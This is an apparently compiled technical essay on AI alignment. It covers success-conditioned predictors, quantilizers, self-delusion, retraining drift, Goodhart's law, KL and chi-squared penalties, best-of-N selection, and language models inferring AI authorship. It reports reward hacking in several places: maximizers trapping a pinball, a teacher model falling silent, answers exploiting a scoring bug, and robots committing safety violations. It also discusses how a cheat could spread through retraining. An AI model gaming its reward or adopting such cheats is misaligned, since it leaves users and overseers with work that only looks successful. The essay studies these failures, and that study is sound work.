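A designer can restore the original ceiling by conditioning only once. Suppose each human driver follows a fixed rule for every situation, and one driver in 10,000 has a rule of driving on the pavement when a tree blocks the road. The system samples one driver, conditional on success, and follows that driver's rule to the end of the trip. Drivers who use the pavement always succeed and the others succeed 99% of the time, so conditioning raises the share of pavement drivers only from 1 to 1.01 in 10,000. No rule becomes more than $1/r$ times as likely as before. If each rule does as much harm when the system follows it as when the driver did, expected harm also rises by a factor of at most $1/r$.

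The system has to commit to a rule rather than a list of movements. The human drivers chose their movements in response to what they saw, so a van that followed a list such as "straight on for a mile, then left" without looking would hit the tree.

An agent that commits to one set of rules loses nearly all of the benefit of conditioning, and the loss can be much larger than one delivery in a hundred. Suppose a software agent has a 50-step task in which each step has a 10% chance of producing an error, and the people it learned from knew the right fix half the time. Those people complete the task 7.7% of the time. An agent that samples one person's rules, conditional on success, and then commits to them will complete it 8.8% of the time. An agent that conditions again after each error will choose the right fix every time, so it will always complete the task. The fixes are harmless and familiar,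 but the committed agent can't look for a better one when the rule it sampled is wrong.

One compromise would be to keep conditioning but monitor $V(s)$, the prior's chance of success from the current situation. Conditioning can make no single action more than $1/V(s)$ times as likely as it was under the prior. A program that handed control to a person whenever $V(s)$ fell below 1% would stop the van at the tree, where the chance is 0.01%. It would never interrupt the software agent, whose chance of finishing is at least 4% even after an error on the first step. This would work only if the model estimated small probabilities reliably, and increases in likelihood within this limit could still build up over a long run.

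Quantilizers have a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* pointed out that actions that each look human can add up to a long-term policy no human would follow. For example, a system that picks from the top tenth of human actions ten times in a row can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it would be for a human. If the system conditioned on blocks of several actions, it would select less often. Russo mentions such blocks for a different reason, as a possible way to make each choice matter more to success. Within a block, however, the system would be slower to respond to anything new, such as a pedestrian.

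### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A system that feeds its own actions back into its predictions can go wrong even if it isn't conditioned on success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes this problem as self-delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. When the model acts, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because the chosen box always did in the records, even though the real chance is one half.

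The prediction would be correct if the expert had made the choice. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the chosen box. Seeing an expert choose is informative, while choosing at random is not:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The "do" marks an action the system took itself. The system should learn from the action's results, but not from the fact that it took the action.

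Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They tested two methods, each in three runs of 20 pulls. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times and won only five times. When it ignored that false evidence, it found the best lever in all three runs.

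Losing didn't deter the model because each losing pull raised its odds that the lever was the best one. An expert is six times as likely to pull a given lever if it is the best, and a loss is a third as likely on the best lever as on another. Each losing pull therefore multiplied the odds by $6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$, when the loss alone should have divided them by 3.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if the guess were correct, because a human author would probably have had a reason for writing it.

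Ortega and colleagues argue that requesting a goal can also cause self-delusion, because the request is the user's choice and not evidence about the world. Asking the van for a successful delivery lowers the model's estimated probability that a tree is ahead from one in a hundred to about one in a million. If there is a tree, the van will correct this error when it arrives and sees it, but nothing corrects the error when the important fact stays hidden.

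Hidden facts also weaken the ceiling on harm, even for a single choice. The ceiling holds only if an action does no more harm when the system takes it than when people took it. Suppose the few drivers who used the pavement did so only when they could see it was empty, and the van's records don't show this. The recorded harm is zero, so the ceiling is zero too. If pedestrians are on the pavement half the time, the van will drive at them on one trip in 200. A maximizer that estimated returns from the same records would be just as badly misled.

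More records of the same kind don't help. Ortega and colleagues show that a system can imitate the expert properly if it has a correct causal model and treats its own past actions as interventions. In effect, it guesses the hidden fact, acts as the expert would if the guess were right, and revises the guess based only on the results. Alternatively, an expert who knows the hidden fact can say, during training, what they would have done at each step. The problem is also smaller when the system's observations reveal the hidden fact.

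Training a model on the outcomes of its own attempts also helps. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a lock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five varied at random, but the experts always knew the code. The model learned that flipping the last switches opens the lock, since experts never got them wrong. When they then trained the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, their measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still opened the lock only about 17% of the time, but it predicted success less confidently.

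The labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model will relearn its own mistakes if its text is simply added to the data for its next round of training. Any improvement has to come from the world's response, because a model trained on unfiltered samples from itself shouldn't change on average, as a commenter on Marks's post argued.

### Retraining on its own successes

Retraining also corrects an error that makes predictors too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win half their games after starting with a heart but only a quarter after starting with a diamond, because they usually choose a heart later. A predictor that conditions on winning makes its first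 choice as if the later ones will be random, so it starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does start with a diamond, it conditions again, plays two more diamonds and wins.

If the predictor trains on its own wins, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time, so the share rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. The overall win rate rises from 67% to 90%. Repetition leads toward the maximizer's policy, as it did for the airport drivers. Douglas and colleagues prove that this also holds for tasks with many steps and chance events, provided the original policy gave every action some probability. They also tested this on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Their model moved first and was conditioned on victory, and it scored 0.71, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the score to 0.83.

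The same process removes the prior's protection. After one round, the van's training data show it driving on the pavement whenever a road is blocked. This reckless behaviour has become the prior, and the new base success rate is 100%, so a ceiling calculated from the new data would imply that conditioning changes nothing. Keeping half of the data human, as Marks suggested, wouldn't help at the tree, because the predictor already took the pavement there every time when all of its data were human.

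Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave these limitations in place. A model that mispredicts which long sequences of actions it could carry out may be easier to control. This safety seems fragile, because ordinary further training would tend to remove it.

### How quickly a discovered cheat spreads

In the comments on Marks's post, Marks and gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disagreed about how quickly such a system would adopt a cheat. Marks argued that one cheat in 10,000 stored runs would spread slowly, because a model that cheated whenever someone asked for a top-5% result would be very bad at predicting the other 499 runs in the top 5%.

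gwern thought one example could be enough. A model that has learned how its environment works can change its plans as soon as it learns something new. Psychologists test for this by moving the food in a T-shaped maze and checking whether a mouse goes straight to the new place after finding it once. A capable agent might not even have to discover the cheat, because someone could simply mention it. gwern was also the critic who objected that one extreme score could change the model's expectations, and thought its behaviour would then "flip instantaneously".

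Marks replied that gwern had misunderstood the design. A program chooses the target from a stored list of past runs, so one extreme score barely changes the target. The model then imitates past runs that reached the target, rather than choosing actions to make reaching it as likely as possible.

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) describes the system that the two were discussing and supports what Marks said about its memory. The memory stores whole runs, starting with the best ones from the original data. The system plays a complete run, adds it to the memory and trains again. Each new run replaces the oldest one, so once the system has played as many runs as the memory holds, none of the original data are left unless the designers deliberately keep some.

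gwern had another worry, that a system which falls far enough behind its target might "go for broke" and cheat in order to reach it. Marks's count doesn't answer this, because it averages over all the top runs, whereas the system conditions on the position it is in. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 stored runs fell badly behind, and the only one that still reached the target did so by cheating. An exact predictor will then cheat every time it falls behind. Cheating would go from one run in 10,000 to one in 20 in a single round. If those runs replaced the old ones, they could fill the whole of the top 5%, leaving the next predictor nothing but cheats to imitate.

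Marks seems right about runs that go normally, and gwern about runs that go badly. The calculation assumes that the target is a minimum score. If the target were exactly 125, a cheat that scores 10,000 wouldn't meet it, although gwern suggested that a system might use a cheat to gain control and then stop at 125. The calculation also assumes an exact predictor, and a real network could generalize more or less from one example than an exact predictor would. Marks proposed testing this in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can put a bucket on its head so that they all look watered, and the experimenters would record how quickly the habit spreads.

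### When imitation becomes reinforcement learning

How far repeated training moves a system from its original prior depends on how often developers collect new data. At one extreme, they collect runs once, keep the successes, train until the model fits them, and stop. The result approximates the conditioned policy for that data. At the other extreme, they collect new runs after every small update. Russo proves that this procedure is REINFORCE, a standard method for maximizing expected return.

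The proof is short. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters and $r(\theta)$ for its success rate. The imitation loss $\ell$ measures how badly the network predicts the actions in successful runs. Training adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes those runs more likely. Averaging this direction over successful runs is the same as averaging it over all runs, counting successes as 1 and failures as 0, and dividing by the success rate. The average over all runs is the direction in which the success rate itself rises fastest. So when the data come from the current network, with parameters $\theta_0$,

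$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0} = \frac{1}{r(\theta_0)}\,\nabla_\theta\, r(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

The factor $1/r$ changes only the size of the step. If developers take further steps on the same data, the equality no longer holds, because the network's policy now differs from the one that produced the runs.

A team that filters for successes, trains briefly and repeats is therefore training an expected-return maximizer, even if each update looks like imitation. Training starts from the original prior, but nothing in the update keeps the network close to it.

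The starting point can still matter, because the method learns only from actions that the network tries. Russo notes that repeated success conditioning doesn't force a system to explore, so progress could stall. If the van started out driving like its human drivers and trained on 100,000 trips this way, it would have only about a 10% chance of ever trying the pavement. The predictor that conditions again at the tree would take the pavement the first time it met one. In this example, repeated training eventually removes the prior's protection, but it makes the system reckless more slowly than conditioning at run time does.

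Recent work on Decision Transformers has moved further toward maximization. Zheng and colleagues relabelled each new run with the return it earned, so that a failed attempt at a high score wouldn't teach the network that such behaviour leads to high scores. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) found that this relabelling is incompatible with the main policy-gradient methods. Training with those methods instead of relabelling gave better results than earlier online versions on several benchmarks. Developers who want the original prior to keep limiting such a system have to add a separate constraint, such as a KL penalty. They would need to measure the penalty from the original model, because measuring it from the latest version would let the system drift a little further in every round.

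## What happens when the measure of success is wrong

Success-conditioned predictors and expected-return maximizers both usually work from a proxy for success, which overrates some actions and underrates others. Any system that selects for high scores will pick overrated actions more often than underrated ones. The damage depends on how strongly the system selects and how large the errors can get.

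### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business and policy decisions. In its simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 100 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.5. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their figures.

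The same thing happens to a maximizer when some roads to the airport have few records. Suppose the driver can also choose from 20 side roads, each of which gets drivers there on time 75% of the time and appears in ten of the 1,000 recorded trips. There is about a 69% chance that at least one side road has a perfect record, which beats the coast road's 90%. If one does, the maximizer sends every driver down it, and a quarter of them are late. The success-conditioned predictor changes little. Ten of the roughly 754 on-time trips used the lucky road, so the predictor picks it 1.3% of the time, compared with its 1% share of all recorded trips.

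Relying on an overestimate is different from assuming good luck. A predictor can have the exact odds at the level crossing and still act as if the barrier will be up. A maximizer would use those odds correctly, but when it has to rely on estimates, it tends to choose the action whose value is most overestimated. More records would correct the maximizer's estimates, but the predictor would still assume good luck.

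More records don't help either system if the proxy itself is wrong. If a phone counts parking at a nearby hotel as an arrival, for example, the error is the same on every trip. A predictor conditioned on a high recorded score can even show both kinds of optimism at once.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate toward the typical value, and move it further when there is less evidence. Someone who knew that side roads are usually about 75% reliable wouldn't be very impressed by ten good trips. If a maximizer made this correction perfectly, its returns would, on average, be no lower than it estimated. But the correction requires designers to know how wrong their estimates can be, and they are least likely to know this when the estimates have a flaw they haven't noticed.

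### What the prior guarantees about hidden costs

Conditioning on success can multiply the average hidden harm by at most $1/r$, where $r$ is the base success rate. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour is. In the table below, each action has a fixed proxy score, and the scores are normally distributed under the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden harm of ordinary behaviour averages 0.01.

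| Success condition | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top half of scores | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Since chance plays no part here, success-conditioned predictors are also quantilizers. Their guaranteed value rises as they are conditioned on a smaller top fraction of outcomes, until about the top 3%, and then falls because the possible harm grows much faster than the score. A plain maximizer has no guaranteed value, because the action it picks could cause all of the harm.

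These figures assume that the base behaviour is safe, meaning that its average hidden cost is small. Carey justifies this assumption by arguing that a good teacher can leave something out of the instructions only if they demonstrate it. For example, a driver who never mentions red lights still stops at them. If the recorded drivers often ran red lights, the average hidden cost would be large, and the ceiling, which is a multiple of that cost, would be larger still.

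The guarantee also assumes that the hidden part of performance can only be a loss. Carey considers the opposite case too, in which the hidden part may be enormously good but never worse than some fixed loss. Either pure imitation or pure maximization then gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer does. If no action could lose more than 0.5, a maximizer that found an action scoring 5 would be sure of at least 4.5, which is more than any row in the table guarantees. The case for staying close to the prior therefore depends on the possibility that some unfamiliar action is far worse than it looks.

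Adding a bonus for resembling people doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has zero probability under the prior. A system that always picks the single action with the best mix of reward and resemblance can therefore still lose without limit.

### Three games with a misleading score

Carey tested these ideas in three simulated games. Each system was given a score that left out something the designer wanted.

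| Game | Score given to the system | What the designer wanted | Recorded human games | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

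Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the recorded games by score, keeping a top fraction of between 1% and 50%, and training a network to imitate those games. This is the same as training on filtered successes, so the results apply directly to success-conditioned predictors.

In all three games, the maximizer earned a high score but performed badly by the designer's standard. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer but rarely beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that kept the top 1% clearly beat imitation, while the more lenient ones roughly matched it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

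Video Pinball is the only one of the three that meets the conditions for the guarantee, so its result is disappointing. Too little data may partly explain it, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four. Hopper had ten times as many recordings, and people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so filtering for lean selected better games. The maximizer, trained on the same score, learned to lean in a way that no longer had anything to do with hopping.

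### Choosing how strongly to select

Designers usually don't know the hidden harm of ordinary behaviour, so they can't look up the best condition in a table. Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests estimating it by measuring the proxy's accuracy on familiar examples that people have already judged and that weren't used to build the proxy. This gives an upper limit on the proxy's average error under the prior, and selection can multiply that error by up to $1/q$. The designers then choose the policy with the highest value in the worst case that this limit allows.

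In the earlier table, this method would stop at about the top 3%. If better testing showed that the average hidden cost was at most 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would stop at about the top 0.3%. In Gillen's simulations, the best policy was often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also excluded the highest-scoring actions because their scores were too unreliable.

Gillen acknowledges that people can only judge outcomes they understand, and that tests on familiar cases provide little evidence about situations that never occur under the prior. Gillen also acknowledges that the calculated limit can be very loose. For one program that recognizes handwritten digits, theory guaranteed an error rate below about 16%, while the estimated rate was 1.8%. A designer who relied on the looser figure would have to select much more gently than necessary. One commenter worried that people would always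 be tempted to allow a little more optimization than the method permits.

Another commenter argued that nearly every way of restraining a policy, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some set of possible errors. If so, designers should first decide which errors they most need to guard against.

### When a higher bar stops helping

Rare, very large errors are especially important. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas studied them in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* using a simple model of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. In their model, the proxy score $U$ is the true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and the system conditions on $U$ being at least $t$.

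If $V$ and $X$ are both normally distributed, values become much rarer with each further step from the average. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. A high total therefore most likely comes from a fairly high true value and a fairly high error. If the two have the same spread, each makes up half of the total on average, so a higher bar still selects better actions.

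When the error is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are much more common, so a very high total is far more likely to come from a huge error and an ordinary true value.

The next table shows the difference for a program that scores answers. Quality and ordinary scoring errors are both normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the version with a bug, one answer in 1,000 gets 100 extra points regardless of its quality.

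| Minimum score | Average quality, no bug | Average quality, with the bug | Accepted answers that triggered the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 6% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 | 30% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.03 | 99% |

With the bug, raising the minimum score improves average quality at first, but by the time the minimum reaches 6, average quality is back to almost exactly what it was without selection. Quality would improve again if the minimum rose above 100, because even an answer with the bug would then need some merit to pass. A truly heavy-tailed error has no largest size, so raising the minimum only selects larger errors.

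Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. In the heavy-tailed case,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so the average true value returns to what it was under the prior. This requires that $V$ has a finite average, that $X$ is independent of $V$, and that large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values. The error must also be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible. In the light-tailed case, the limit is infinite. Here the two must again be independent, extreme errors must become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, and $V$ must have a finite average but no upper limit.

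It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value $V$. The paper gives an example in which $V$ is normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. This proxy is perfectly accurate for exceptional answers, but a very high score almost always belongs to an ordinary answer with a large error, so the true value stops rising as the score increases. Kwa and colleagues say it returns to 0. The limit seems to be 1 instead, because high scores still favour the top of the ordinary range, but this doesn't change their conclusion.

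Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, criticized the original post for assuming independence at all. People usually worry that a proxy will work in familiar conditions but fail in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans.

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since the system only ends up where it started. Kwa and Thomas replied that nothing worse can happen when errors are independent, but that a very capable system no better aligned than its prior could still be disastrous. If a predictor's prior is safe, independent errors therefore waste effort without causing harm. Harm becomes more likely when high-scoring errors tend to be harmful, and the $1/r$ ceiling is then the remaining protection.

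### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty is meant to keep a maximizer in the region where its proxy works. However, the penalty depends on the average change in log-probability, so a policy can make an extreme outcome vastly more likely with very little penalty, as long as the outcome remains rare.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ under the prior is $1/t^3$. A policy that raised the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% would add at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the prior of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead made scores above a million occur once in 100,000 runs would gain at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This result does not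 require the error in the score to be independent of true value. If true value is light-tailed, these policies are hardly better than the prior, because they behave like it almost all the time.

Chi-squared divergence, the measure Russo used for success conditioning, does detect these changes. It is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A bounded score rules them out, but capped rewards would, for example, give a stock-trading system no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, including those of 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A search for high-scoring nonsense found little worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required about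 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

These tests couldn't cover every possible text. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as training raised reward model scores, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably weren't independent.

We can also use the scoring bug to compare different rules at the same distance from the prior. The table includes best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers from the prior and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each rule below the first row is about 3.6 nats from the prior.

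| Rule | Answers that trigger the bug | Average quality, with the bug | Average quality, no bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prior | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Condition on the top 2.7% of scores | 3.7% | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Maximizer with a KL penalty | 62% | 0.07 | 1.90 |

If the scores are correct, the penalised maximizer gets the most quality for its distance from the prior. With the bug, it gets almost none, because it responds to the size of a score and 100 extra points outweigh any difference in quality. The other two rules use only the ranking, so a 100-point bug affects them no more than a 10-point one.

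The protection comes from using ranks, not from prediction itself. A predictor that weights answers by the exponential of their scores would have the same policy as the penalised maximizer. The maximizer could get similar protection if its designers converted scores to percentiles first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-$N$ in which the number of samples varies at random. When the scores are percentiles and both policies have the same average score, this version's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal penalised policy's.

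### How good the proxy has to be

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does not assume independence, only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the prior. A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys, because on ordinary roads faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the prior.

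For a single choice, their argument gives a simple bound. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and measure gains over the prior in standard deviations. Moving the policy can shift the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true value by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. So

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Conditioning on the top fraction $r$ of fixed scores gives a chi-squared divergence of $1/r - 1$. If the scores are normally distributed, selecting the top half is sure to improve the true value when the correlation between the proxy and the true value is above about 0.60. The correlation has to exceed 0.81 for the top 10% and 0.96 for the top 1%. Selecting on a weaker proxy might still improve the true value, but the result no longer follows from this argument.

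Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and in language-model training. Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward below the prior's in all four. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's distribution of situations and actions and the prior's prevented this and still allowed some improvement. This penalty often did better than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the chosen strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is weaker.

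In a comment on the original post, a co-author welcomed the result but thought it would be useful only if the prior was already capable. If a policy can't make any outcome vastly more likely than it is under the prior, it can't often do things the prior almost never does.

### When the prior is only a model of trusted people

All these penalties measure distance from a model that may not accurately represent the people it learned from. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues about simple, unprecedented behaviour applies to an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation, which no real system does. Their experiment with Mixtral shows a similar weakness in a language model.

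Mixtral wrote both sides of a chat between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get replies that a separate program scored as cheerful, while limiting the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole chat. An empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a chat has gone silent, the original model is also likely to continue with silence.

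Another language model compared the chats and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat version 85%. Longer chats with the same total allowance were no less silent, despite a smaller average divergence per word. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

A success-conditioned predictor could use at most the same 10 nats if it were conditioned on an outcome that occurs once in about 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like the silent ones, so the model seems to overestimate how often the people it learned from would be silent. A predictor would inherit this error, because its limit also applies to its distance from the model rather than from the people.

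The proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it, so it never takes an action to which one of those models gives zero probability. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. The imitator uses the leftover probability to ask for help, which it does less often as it learns.

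### Measurements with flawed scorers

Most recent measurements involve best-of-$N$ sampling, which needs no training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" versions of their chat models. Best-of-$N$ behaves much like a predictor conditioned on the top $1/N$ of scores.

Khalaf and colleagues measured the effect with 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. They treated one reward model as the true standard and trained much smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In the runs where reward hacking appeared, true quality rose with $N$ and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In some runs the proxy was so poor that any selection made the answers worse.

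They also present a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This can't hold for every proxy, because quality could rise and fall repeatedly as scores become more extreme. If there is only one peak, though, designers can find it by checking a sample of answers against the true standard.

Soft selection, which usually picks high-scoring answers but not always the highest, reduces the problem. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$N$ with about 50 or more samples. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

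There is less evidence comparing selection with reinforcement learning. Kwa and Thomas cite an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the two methods improved and then over-optimized at the same relative rate. Kwa and Thomas therefore assume by default that training does about as well as conditioning. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-$N$, but that reinforcement learning can do better with a less accurate one.

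None of these experiments also trains a model on filtered successes, but simple arithmetic gives part of the comparison. A model that learned perfectly from best-of-10 answers would produce the same answers as best-of-10 sampling. Three rounds of this training would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,000 answers from the original model. The share of answers that trigger the scoring bug would rise from 1% after one round to 63% after three.

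The newest measurements concern robots and include safety. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model on 60 simulated tasks, such as moving objects without touching a nearby human hand. Before each short movement, the model proposed up to 75 options, and a simulator predicted each option's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the simulator's predictions.

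| Selection method | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selecting with a flawed simulator was slightly better than not selecting, but it achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Some tasks went much worse. In one group involving human safety, raising the number of options from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In a task with a banana, going from 5 to 50 options doubled violations from 40% to 80%. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and the banana figures come from only ten runs each.

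Soft selection helped here too. With one type of simulator error, it raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%, but no single setting was best for every type.

A stricter safety rule did not solve the problem. The researchers discarded every movement that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the most progress. When the predicted positions of objects contained random errors, the number of unsafe movements chosen rose from 95 with 5 options to 161 with 75 options. The simulator had rated all of these movements as safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

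## What a simulator infers when asked for an unlikely success

Conditioning a large language model on success would carry another danger even if success were measured perfectly. In the driver and gambler examples, the condition mainly changed which action the system picked. With a language model, it also changes what the model infers about who wrote the text and the world that produced it.

Hubinger and colleagues explain this with the example of buried treasure. If people discover treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it is almost certainly in the ground already. Conditioning on the discovery therefore makes a model predict that the treasure is there today, although the request has no effect on whether it is. In the same way, conditioning on an excellent research paper makes a model predict whatever usually leads to excellent papers, such as a talented author or years of preparation. This is useful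 because a user can describe the start of a project and ask for its results a year later, and the model will infer the work in between.

The circumstances a model infers can be hard to foresee, and more information can make them stranger. Suppose a user conditions on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If the model also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation no longer fits, and it might instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

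### Conditioning on evidence instead of facts

A user can only give a language model text, from which the model infers what kind of world would contain it, so the user can't make the model take a fact about the world as given. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on text in this way an observation conditional. They borrow an example from Paul Christiano and others in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the diamond being in the vault would rule out a theft, but if the model is conditioned only on the camera showing a diamond, a thief could still have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens.

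A language model's "camera" is the process that collects web pages, filters them and turns them into training data. Someone who asks for a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is conditioning on the title, whether or not the paper is right. When Hubinger and colleagues gave this title to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", after an alignment research group, it wrote a report presented as a solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only an imitation of such a report.

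The most likely source of an extraordinary title may be a joke or a piece of fiction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling these out with more evidence, such as technical reviews, signed endorsements and a date other than 1 April. But each detail that makes a joke less likely makes the other explanations more likely, and some of those are worse than a joke.

### When an AI becomes the likeliest author

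In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer's. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields as AI improves, so that asking for outstanding work increasingly means asking for an AI's work. They saw a hint of this when GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". But developers had already fine-tuned that model as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

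Bayes' rule shows how quickly the likeliest author can change. Suppose that, for documents of a certain kind, a model expects people to write 1,000 for every one that a highly capable AI writes. A user asks for a result so good that only one human document in 100,000 contains it, compared with one in ten of the AI's. The result is then 10,000 times as likely to appear in a document by the AI, and

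$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{human})} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 10$$

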